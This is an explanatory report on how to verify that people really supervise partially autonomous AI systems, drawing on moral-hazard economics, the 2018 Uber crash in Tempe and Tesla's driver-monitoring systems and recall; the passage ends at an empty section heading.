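# Verifying how much human supervision a partially autonomous AI receives

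## What a claim of human supervision asserts

A partially autonomous AI system acts by itself most of the time but depends on a person to notice and correct some of its failures. A familiar example is a car that steers and brakes on the motorway while its driver watches. Others include software that recommends which insurance claims to refuse, and coding agents that edit files and run commands once someone has agreed. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, will usually say that a person supervises it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that bad design can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

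A typical claim of human supervision is that "a trained person supervises the system at all times." This combines at least four claims: the supervisor is present, pays attention to what the system is doing, can recognise an error while there is still time to act on it, and has both the authority and the means to stop the system. An inspector could not confirm all of these just by walking in and looking.

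In practice, some of these parts can be present without the others. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes one such case. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors could in principle override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared questions from their superiors. Those managers' advisors were present and may well have been paying attention, but they lacked the authority that "supervise" implies.

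Recognition can fail even when authority and effort are both present, so seeing supervisors hard at work doesn't show that they recognize errors. The same EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who checked AI agents' work from a record of the agents' steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display made participants more confident in their verdicts but not meaningfully more accurate.

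In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set slightly different requirements for an effective supervisor: causal power over the system, "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation to see what needs doing), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. They add to the four parts above a distinction between two causes of inattention. A supervisor may fail to watch because the job is too dull for anyone to stay focused on, or because they would rather do something else, and an employer who wants to fix the problem needs to know which.

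Because supervision needs all of its parts to work, their failures compound. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure where nothing better exists. If 80 per cent of the system's errors pass in front of a supervisor, who notices half of those and fixes 90 per cent of the ones they notice, supervision corrects 36 per cent of the errors. An inspector who checks only the staff rota learns something about coverage but nothing about detection or remediation.

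### Before, during and after

"Supervises" can describe very different activities. A person may approve each action before the system takes it, watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, or review what it did afterwards. Engineers call these having a human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that monitoring may cover every output or only samples, and that some of it happens only when an affected person asks. Under nearly all of these arrangements, a deployer could say that humans supervise the system.

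What a supervisor can catch depends heavily on what they see and when. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan but cannot catch a wrong value in one of the low-level commands that carry it out. Someone who watches the commands as they run might catch it, if the system runs slowly enough for a person to follow. Someone who reviews them the next day has as much time as they want but can only repair the damage. That may be enough for a fraudulent bank transfer, which the bank can often reverse, but not for a collision.

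Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight and call the two together "supervision". Control means operational measures that act before or during the system's operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, or give people reasons to avoid future ones. The distinction is not always clear. They count a person who watches in real time and triggers an intervention as exercising "active oversight", and they concede that one can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as a single system with a person in the loop or as a machine with a separate overseer. Legal usage also differs from theirs. Lauber-Rönsberg reads the "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act as taking place during use and requiring somebody who can stop or override the system, which is closer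 to what Manheim and Homewood call control.

The distinction between oversight and control is still useful, because deployers often present oversight as control. A deployer that only reviews a sample of last month's decisions has oversight but no control, and should not claim both. Manheim and Homewood say the deployer must name the risk and the method of supervision, and argue that the method is sufficient for that risk.

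The forms of supervision also leave different records. An approval creates a timestamped log entry even if the approver didn't read what they approved, while watching leaves no record unless a camera or sensor records the watcher.

### Moral hazard

A shopkeeper who insures the shop against burglary will probably take a little less care than before, because locking up properly every night is a nuisance, the insurer now bears most of the loss from a break-in, and the insurer cannot see the locks. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take too little care when care is a burden to the person taking it and others cannot observe it. It can occur without dishonesty or insurance. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a student group project, where everyone shares the grade, the professor cannot see who did the work, and a student may rationally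 leave it to the others.

Supervising a machine fits the pattern closely. Watching a system that is working well is tedious, a missed error often harms someone other than the supervisor, and an attentive supervisor looks much like an inattentive one from the outside. Anyone who relies on the supervisor must therefore judge by signals. One signal is the outcome, meaning whether harm occurred. The others are supervision metrics, meaning any recorded quantities that a deployer offers as evidence of supervision, such as where the supervisor's eyes pointed, how long a review took, or what share of the system's proposals the supervisor accepted.

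*Moral hazard and observability* (1979), by the economist Bengt Holmström, gives the standard test for which signals deserve any weight. Its informativeness principle holds that a signal is worth using if and only if an observer can learn something about the person's effort from it that they could not learn from the outcome alone. If *a* is effort, *x* the outcome and *y* the extra signal, the signal is useless exactly when the joint probability of *x* and *y* factors into *g(x, y) · h(x, a)*, which means that once *x* is known, the probability of any particular *y* is the same whatever the effort was.

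Holmström's own example is a machine repairman whose diligence affects how long a machine runs before it breaks. The owner sees only the running time. If the machine also contains a part the repairman can't influence, finding out which part failed is valuable because it helps the owner separate bad work from bad luck, even though it doesn't measure diligence. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the opposite case. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds nothing to what the insurer knows about the precautions. As evidence of attention, a training certificate has the same weakness. It may bear on whether the supervisor can recognise an error, but the supervisor would hold it whether or not they were watching at a given time.

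Under this principle, weak evidence can be valuable. Holmström concluded that even the most casual supervision of a worker can benefit both sides, and that checking at random, or only after a bad outcome, can save money and still be informative. But he stated explicitly that the result does not establish how valuable a signal is, and it leaves out the costs of collecting and using the signal. In his later Nobel lecture, he considers a harder problem, in which a worker can raise a measured score either by doing the job or by an activity that affects only the score. The more the employer presses for a high score, the more the worker does of the second activity. His example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to sell more products opened accounts that their customers had not asked for.

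### Why a clean record proves little

Deployers first cite the outcome as evidence, such as the system having run for a year without anyone being hurt. Holmström's method for judging how strong this evidence is takes the ratio of how likely the outcome would be with high effort to how likely it would be with low effort.

Suppose a system errs once in 100,000 cases, and any error the supervisor misses causes visible harm. An attentive supervisor catches 90 per cent of errors and an inattentive one catches 10 per cent. Over 10,000 cases, the chance of a clean record, meaning no visible harm, is about 99 per cent with the attentive supervisor and about 91 per cent with the inattentive one. Because these chances differ by a factor of only 1.08, a regulator who began with even odds that the supervisor was attentive would then put the probability at about 52 per cent. Raising the odds to twenty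 to one would take about 375,000 clean cases.

If the system instead errs once in 1,000 cases, a clean run of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance with the attentive supervisor and roughly a 0.01 per cent chance with the inattentive one, a ratio of about 3,000. A clean record is therefore good evidence of supervision for a bad system, though it is nearly worthless for a good one. The inattentive supervisor is nine times as likely to let any given error through, however rare errors are, so for a good system a single accident shifts the odds far more than a year without one.

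The detection rate, which is the share of the system's actual errors that a supervisor notices and corrects, would distinguish the two supervisors directly. To calculate it, somebody has to know about the errors the supervisor missed, and in ordinary operation usually nobody does. Some organisations deal with this problem by planting known errors in the work.

The approval rate, the share of the system's proposals that the supervisor accepts, is much easier to obtain and much harder to interpret. A perfect supervisor would approve 99 per cent of proposals from a system that errs in 1 per cent of cases. If the system errs in 5 per cent of cases, the same rate means the supervisor accepted at least four in five of the errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable oversight, and calls for reviews of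 individual cases alongside the numbers.

People also become less watchful over a machine that rarely fails, which is called automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a scale for measuring people's disposition to it, gives the usual criteria: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. Researchers have found complacency in experts as well as novices, and more often with highly reliable systems. Sterz and colleagues note that turning to other tasks is rational when a system works well, and that if nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

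It is debatable how much of this is moral hazard, in which the supervisor saves effort and somebody else bears the harm from a missed error. Some of the inattention looks like a choice. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, engineering models of monitoring assume that people look at something according to the expected value of looking and the effort it takes, and a falling error rate lowers that value. (For the same reason, paying supervisors for accuracy works less well as systems improve.) But some of the inattention is incapacity. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not keep up efficient attention over hours. Incentives and cameras can influence the choice, but they will do much less for a person who cannot stay attentive and needs shorter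 shifts or a different job. And where a missed error would do little harm, an occasional glance may be the right amount of watching rather than moral hazard.

### The deployer's own hidden effort

A regulator checking a deployer faces much the same problem as a deployer checking a supervisor. Supervision costs the deployer wages and slows its work, part of the harm from a lapse falls on customers or passers-by, and the regulator cannot see what happens inside the deployer's operations. Unlike a supervisor, the deployer also holds the records. It decides what to log, how long to keep the logs, whether anyone examines them, and which figure to publish. Manheim and Homewood note that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least not to look for them aggressively, and argue that without public or externally reviewed documentation, a claim of supervision is indistinguishable from "safety-washing".

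The two kinds of slackness reinforce each other. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare, ran from 2016 to 2019 with employees formally responsible for checking its debt notices. According to the EDPS, internal targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees passed them through without proper review. In neglecting review, those employees were largely doing what their employer rewarded. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. If supervisors follow the deployer's priorities, a deployer that dislikes interruptions will get few of them, even without a written instruction to stop checking.

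A deployer may also have reason to collect evidence of supervision but not examine it. Storing footage takes little effort and supports the claim of supervision, while watching it might reveal a lapse that somebody then has to deal with. But once the supervisor realizes that nobody will ever watch the footage, it gives them no reason to take care.

Regulators know that supervision can be for show. EU guidelines quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), state that an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". Such fabrication is harder to detect than to forbid. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes sensible measures, such as workload limits for each shift, samples of decision logs, artificial anomalies to keep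 operators alert, and the power to halt the whole system without reprisal. However, the checklist is a self-assessment tool completed by the organisation whose supervision is in doubt, and it states that it should not be used as a formal test of compliance.

Whatever evidence a deployer produces, then, there are four things to ask about it:

1. What was recorded, and what did the deployer leave unrecorded?
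2. Who looked at the record, and could they act on what they saw?
3. What did it measure: presence, attention, recognition of errors, or the power to stop the system?
4. Could people satisfy the measure without supervising? Sensors that infer attention from force on a steering wheel are a plain case, since, as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes, drivers can place an object on the wheel and look elsewhere.

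## Uber's test car in Tempe: recordings that were rarely reviewed

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the system, and to take over when the system failed. A camera inside the car filmed her throughout the trip.

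The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave investigators the system's log and the footage, so they could compare what the car was doing with where its operator was looking, almost second by second. Uber had been collecting such footage for months but had seldom looked at it.

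### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle; system predicts no collision | Looking down |
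| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

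The system detected Herzberg early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her past positions. Without that record, it treated her as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, until 1.2 seconds before impact.

By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although the police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. If braking within the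 limit could still prevent a crash after the pause, the system would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

Volvo's automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

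With Volvo's automatic braking off and Uber's restricted, only the operator, Vasquez, could brake hard. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, but Vasquez had about one second.

### What the footage contained

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. Investigators found that Vasquez spent nearly 11 minutes, or 34 per cent of the moving time, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least three seconds. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

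The footage shows where her eyes pointed but not what she was looking at, because the bottom of the console was outside the camera's view. Vasquez had put a phone there before setting off, and streaming companies' records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators noted the system's mistakes, but the tablet's log contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

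In all of these accounts her eyes were off the road, so the dispute makes little difference to whether anyone was supervising the car. It matters more for preventing another lapse, because an employer can ban watching television at the wheel, but if operators are reading work messages instead, the employer has helped to cause the problem.

### What Uber checked

Uber banned phone use at the wheel and treated it as grounds for dismissal. It told the NTSB that managers spot-checked the footage at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible infraction. Uber could not document how often the checks happened, because it kept records only of checks that found something wrong.

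Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed footage and found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. This could mean that the checks were working or that phone use was widespread. Uber's records don't show which, because nobody recorded the checks that found nothing, and 18 violations would be far more worrying in 20 checks than in 5,000. Even a known total would be hard to interpret, because checks prompted by tip-offs tend to overstate how common phone use is and miss operators whom nobody has reported.

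Nobody had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no evidence that Uber had examined any footage of her before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, but none of these measured whether she watched the road. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

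Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB thought the second person provided an extra chance to spot hazards and reminded the driver of their responsibilities. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, saw complacency in the company as well as in the operator. In his view, Uber decided it could do without the observer because things were going well.

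Removing the second operator from the car probably weakened the spot-checks too. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* notes that Uber had encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules. If managers mostly looked at footage after such a report, the person most likely to make one was no longer in the car.

### Ten moments at random

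It would not have taken much reviewing to notice the problem on this trip. Suppose a manager had drawn ten moments at random from the 31.5 moving minutes and looked at a still image from each. Each still had a 66 per cent chance of missing the downward gaze, so the chance that all ten missed it is

0.66¹⁰ ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 per cent.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the draws are independent, which is true if the manager picks each moment separately from the whole trip, even though the glances came in clusters. A busy reviewer is more likely to watch one short clip, and its frames are not independent. Either a single 26.5-second look down or a spell of watching the road can fill a ten-second clip, so ten neighbouring frames may contain little more information than one. In the extreme case where all ten frames show the same thing, the chance of missing the downward gaze is 66 per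 cent.

One downward glance would also prove little, because drivers check the speedometer and Uber's operators had a tablet to use. Suppose a conscientious operator looks down 5 per cent of the time. If a manager reviewed ten random stills, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one showed the operator looking down. It would be better to review 30 stills and follow up only if five or more showed a downward gaze. That rule would flag a trip like Vasquez's about 99 per cent of the time and the conscientious operator's less than 2 per cent of the time.

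Uber had 254 operators in Tempe and 16 people supervising them. Reviewing five minutes of each operator's recordings every week would have taken about 21 hours a week in total, or roughly 80 minutes per supervisor.

The 34 per cent also comes from a single trip, which investigators studied because it ended in a death, and a larger sample of stills would not fix this weakness in the calculation. If Vasquez had behaved similarly on many earlier trips, routine sampling would very probably have revealed it in time for Uber to retrain or dismiss her, but reviewing her past footage would have revealed nothing if that night was unusual. Regular checks might still have changed her behaviour if operators knew about them and expected consequences.

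After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car. It also installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a manager, who examines the video. A lapse can therefore prompt a review without anyone having to report it.

### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's role does not include assigning legal blame.

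Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen once it put her in the car alone. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts, and Arizona suspended its permission to test. But only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, although Uber had the footage and the power to act on it. If companies expect blame to be divided this way, they have less reason to review what their cameras record.

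### Rules for companies that test with operators

The NTSB cannot regulate, so it recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, require a safety self-assessment from any company testing an automated driving system on public roads. NHTSA should also evaluate whether each company's plan included appropriate safeguards, among them "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement". The board asked Arizona to require companies to apply with a plan for managing operator inattention, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. In 2019 Arizona still required no more of companies testing with a person in the car than of ordinary motorists. According to IEEE Spectrum, the state's oversight committee for self-driving cars had met only twice, and officials had collected no information from companies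 to monitor the safety of their operations.

The federal self-assessments were still voluntary in May 2026, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Covington adds that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on them, and that companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires much more under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before driverless testing, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver in the car, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV evaluates the safety case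 and may bring in outside experts.

The last published draft of these rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. The California Code of Regulations' *Autonomous Vehicle Test Driver Training Program*, as it stood in 2024, also required companies to train their test drivers and give the state an outline of the course. Such requirements would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the NTSB found that Vasquez's licence, experience and knowledge of the system were not factors.

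Regulators have also found it hard to choose what to count. California used to require annual reports of disengagements, the times when the operator or the system ended automated driving. The NTSB cites Koopman and Osyk's criticism that a company could reduce this number by making its system slower to disengage, which might make testing more dangerous. The new reporting rules focus on events such as system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, which concern the car's performance more than the operator's attention.

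Neither the DMV's announcement nor Covington's summary mentions a duty to film test drivers or review the footage. But the draft rules require a safety case to include evidence of operational safety, so the DMV could ask how a company selects footage for review and whether it logs the checks that find no problems.

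## Tesla's driver monitoring: from steering-wheel sensors to cabin cameras

Uber could have assigned managers to watch footage of its operators. A company that sells partially autonomous cars to the public may have millions of drivers, none of whom work for it, so it relies on a driver-monitoring system in each car. The system uses sensors and software to infer from a driver's hands, head and eyes whether they are paying attention, and warns them if they don't seem to be.

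Tesla sells two systems that depend on driver monitoring. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Engineers class both as Level 2, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), Tesla says both require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. The driver is therefore the supervisor, and Tesla is in the deployer's position, since it sells the cars on the understanding that drivers will supervise them.

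### From sensor to warning

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A monitor measures something physical, and its software infers from the measurement whether the driver is paying attention. It can err by warning an attentive driver (a false alarm) or by failing to warn an inattentive one (a miss).

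| Measurement | What the software infers | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning force (torque) on the wheel | Hands are on the wheel | Hands rest too lightly to register | Hand on the wheel, eyes on a phone |
| Angle of the head | Driver faces the road | Driver turns to check a blind spot | Face forward, eyes down |
| Direction of the eyes | Driver looks at the road | Driver watches a hazard to one side | Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere |
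| Eyelid closure | Driver is awake | Driver squints into low sun | Drowsy driver with open eyes |

A torque sensor registers hands only if they turn the wheel slightly, so a driver holding the wheel still on a straight road may get a warning. A camera provides more information. Its software finds the face in each frame and locates points such as the corners of the eyes. It uses the arrangement of those points to work out the angle of the head, the position of the pupils to work out the direction of gaze, and the gap between the lids to work out how far the eyes are open. A single frame of closed eyes could just be a blink, so the software has to measure how long they stay closed.

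Even a perfect gaze reading would not close the last gap in the table. *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022) quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who says study after study has confirmed that "people can look engaged and not be engaged". In Volvo's test-track experiments, for example, some drivers watched the road and still crashed.

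The designer must also decide how long the monitor should wait before warning the driver. A short wait causes annoying warnings when drivers are only checking a mirror, but a long one misses real lapses. At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so if the monitor allows five seconds of inattention, the car travels about 156 metres before the driver is warned.

Most monitors start with gentle warnings and escalate, partly to avoid startling the driver into swerving. In the 2020 Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, Autopilot first silently showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a message to apply a slight turning force to the wheel. This stage could last 15 seconds. The icon then turned red and the car sounded one short tone, then two. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, for the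 rest of the trip. The car sometimes skipped stages.

Those cars had cameras facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use them for monitoring at the time. The American product-testing magazine Consumer Reports evaluated Tesla's camera-based monitoring in late 2021 and judged it inadequate to ensure that drivers were paying full attention (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla fixed one weakness by June 2022, but only for FSD.

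### Crashes with hands on the wheel

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier crashes. By June 2022, when it published *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), it was examining 16 such crashes. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds.

In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet all 11 cars had registered hands on the wheel. Only two drivers had received a warning from the monitor in the last five minutes. NHTSA observed that drivers might be complying with the monitoring system as Tesla had designed it.

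A rough calculation shows that a record of hands on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. Suppose these 11 drivers were inattentive and typical of inattentive drivers. If such drivers satisfied the sensor only 76 per cent of the time, the chance that all 11 would do so is 0.76¹¹, or about 5 per cent, so the true share is probably higher. Even if attentive drivers always satisfied the sensor, a reading of hands on the wheel would multiply the odds that the driver is attentive by at most about 1.3. The real figure could be somewhat larger because crashes are a biased sample. A driver whose hands are off the wheel gets a warning and may look up in time to avoid a crash, which keeps that driver out of the crash records.

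The investigation ended in April 2024 with a much larger review. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear. The most informative group is the 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people.

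For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with an identifiable driver response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that these drivers had crashed despite meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria.

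The crashes in the lower half of the table are hard for any monitor to prevent, because a hazard can appear and the car can hit it within the few seconds of inattention that the monitor allows. Stricter monitoring would have had a better chance of preventing the 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or longer.

NHTSA also called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a weak monitor with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering, and Autosteer switched off if the driver persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Taking part in the driving is one way for drivers to stay attentive, and Tesla's design could discourage it.

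None of this shows how often drivers using Autopilot stop paying attention, because the review covers only crashes. It leaves out lapses that ended harmlessly and times when an attentive driver stepped in.

### The recall, and whether it worked

In Tempe, the person who stopped watching received the criminal penalty. NHTSA took a different approach to Tesla, stating in 2022 that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect in it, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable. On that view, a company that relies on human supervision has to design for the attention people will actually give.

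On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about two million cars. It accepted in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update. According to text quoted by Teslarati, a Tesla news site, the update included more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to turn Autosteer on and off, extra checks when drivers used it away from motorways, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show sustained responsibility.

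When NHTSA closed its investigation four months later, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites both post-update crashes and preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. This lets the person whose attention is in doubt decide whether to be monitored more closely, and the drivers who most need monitoring may be the least likely to choose it.

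NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. A September 2026 Reuters report, carried by Claims Journal, mentions the recall and two later investigations of FSD but no outcome for this query. If the query is still open, NHTSA has spent more than two and a half years examining whether a software update made drivers more attentive.

The later investigations mainly concern how FSD drives. One covers reports of cars breaking traffic laws. The other, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026, bears more directly on supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD had failed to detect conditions such as glare that impaired its cameras, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In some crashes it had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Even an attentive driver who can see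 the glare may have no way of knowing that the software has lost track of the car in front.

### How drivers adapt to the warnings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how people respond to driver monitoring over time. Mueller and colleagues gave each of 14 drivers a Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each received about 90 minutes of training. Cameras filmed the driver, the display and the road. Trained annotators recorded frame by frame what the drivers did with their hands, where they looked and what else they were doing, from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after.

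The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, 98 per cent of which ended at the first, silent stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

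Footage from around the first-stage warnings shows that drivers became less attentive, although a company that published only the second row could report a large improvement in attention. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Glances away from the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a warning stopped. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the warnings and found "windows of opportunity" to do other things without setting off the later stages.

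The sensor's false alarms may have contributed to this. In about half of the first-stage warnings that annotators could code, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. That was true at the start of 80 per cent of warnings in the first week, but only 43 per cent in the fourth. Perhaps drivers began by holding the wheel as Tesla instructed, received warnings anyway, and learned that an occasional nudge would stop the warnings. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people trained to think that paying attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that. These drivers resemble Holmström's worker, who raises a measured score without doing more of the job.

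The results can also be read more favourably, because the drivers had fewer long lapses by the end, and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. Nine of the lockouts came in the first week and one in the fourth. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that firm safeguards can change behaviour. They suggest that earlier warnings and faster escalation might narrow the windows, although nobody has yet tested that. IIHS acknowledges that the overall effect on safety is hard to measure, because frequent short lapses can also add up.

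The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. It had no comparison group, so the changes could partly reflect growing familiarity with the car itself, and Tesla updated the software several times during the study. The annotators examined only the periods around warnings, and they could not code glances for about a third of the first-stage warnings. Still, a separate IIHS study of 29 people driving Volvos with partial automation found a similar pattern. Drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than off, and two of the three groups did so more in the second half of the month.

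### Sleeping drivers and the missing denominator

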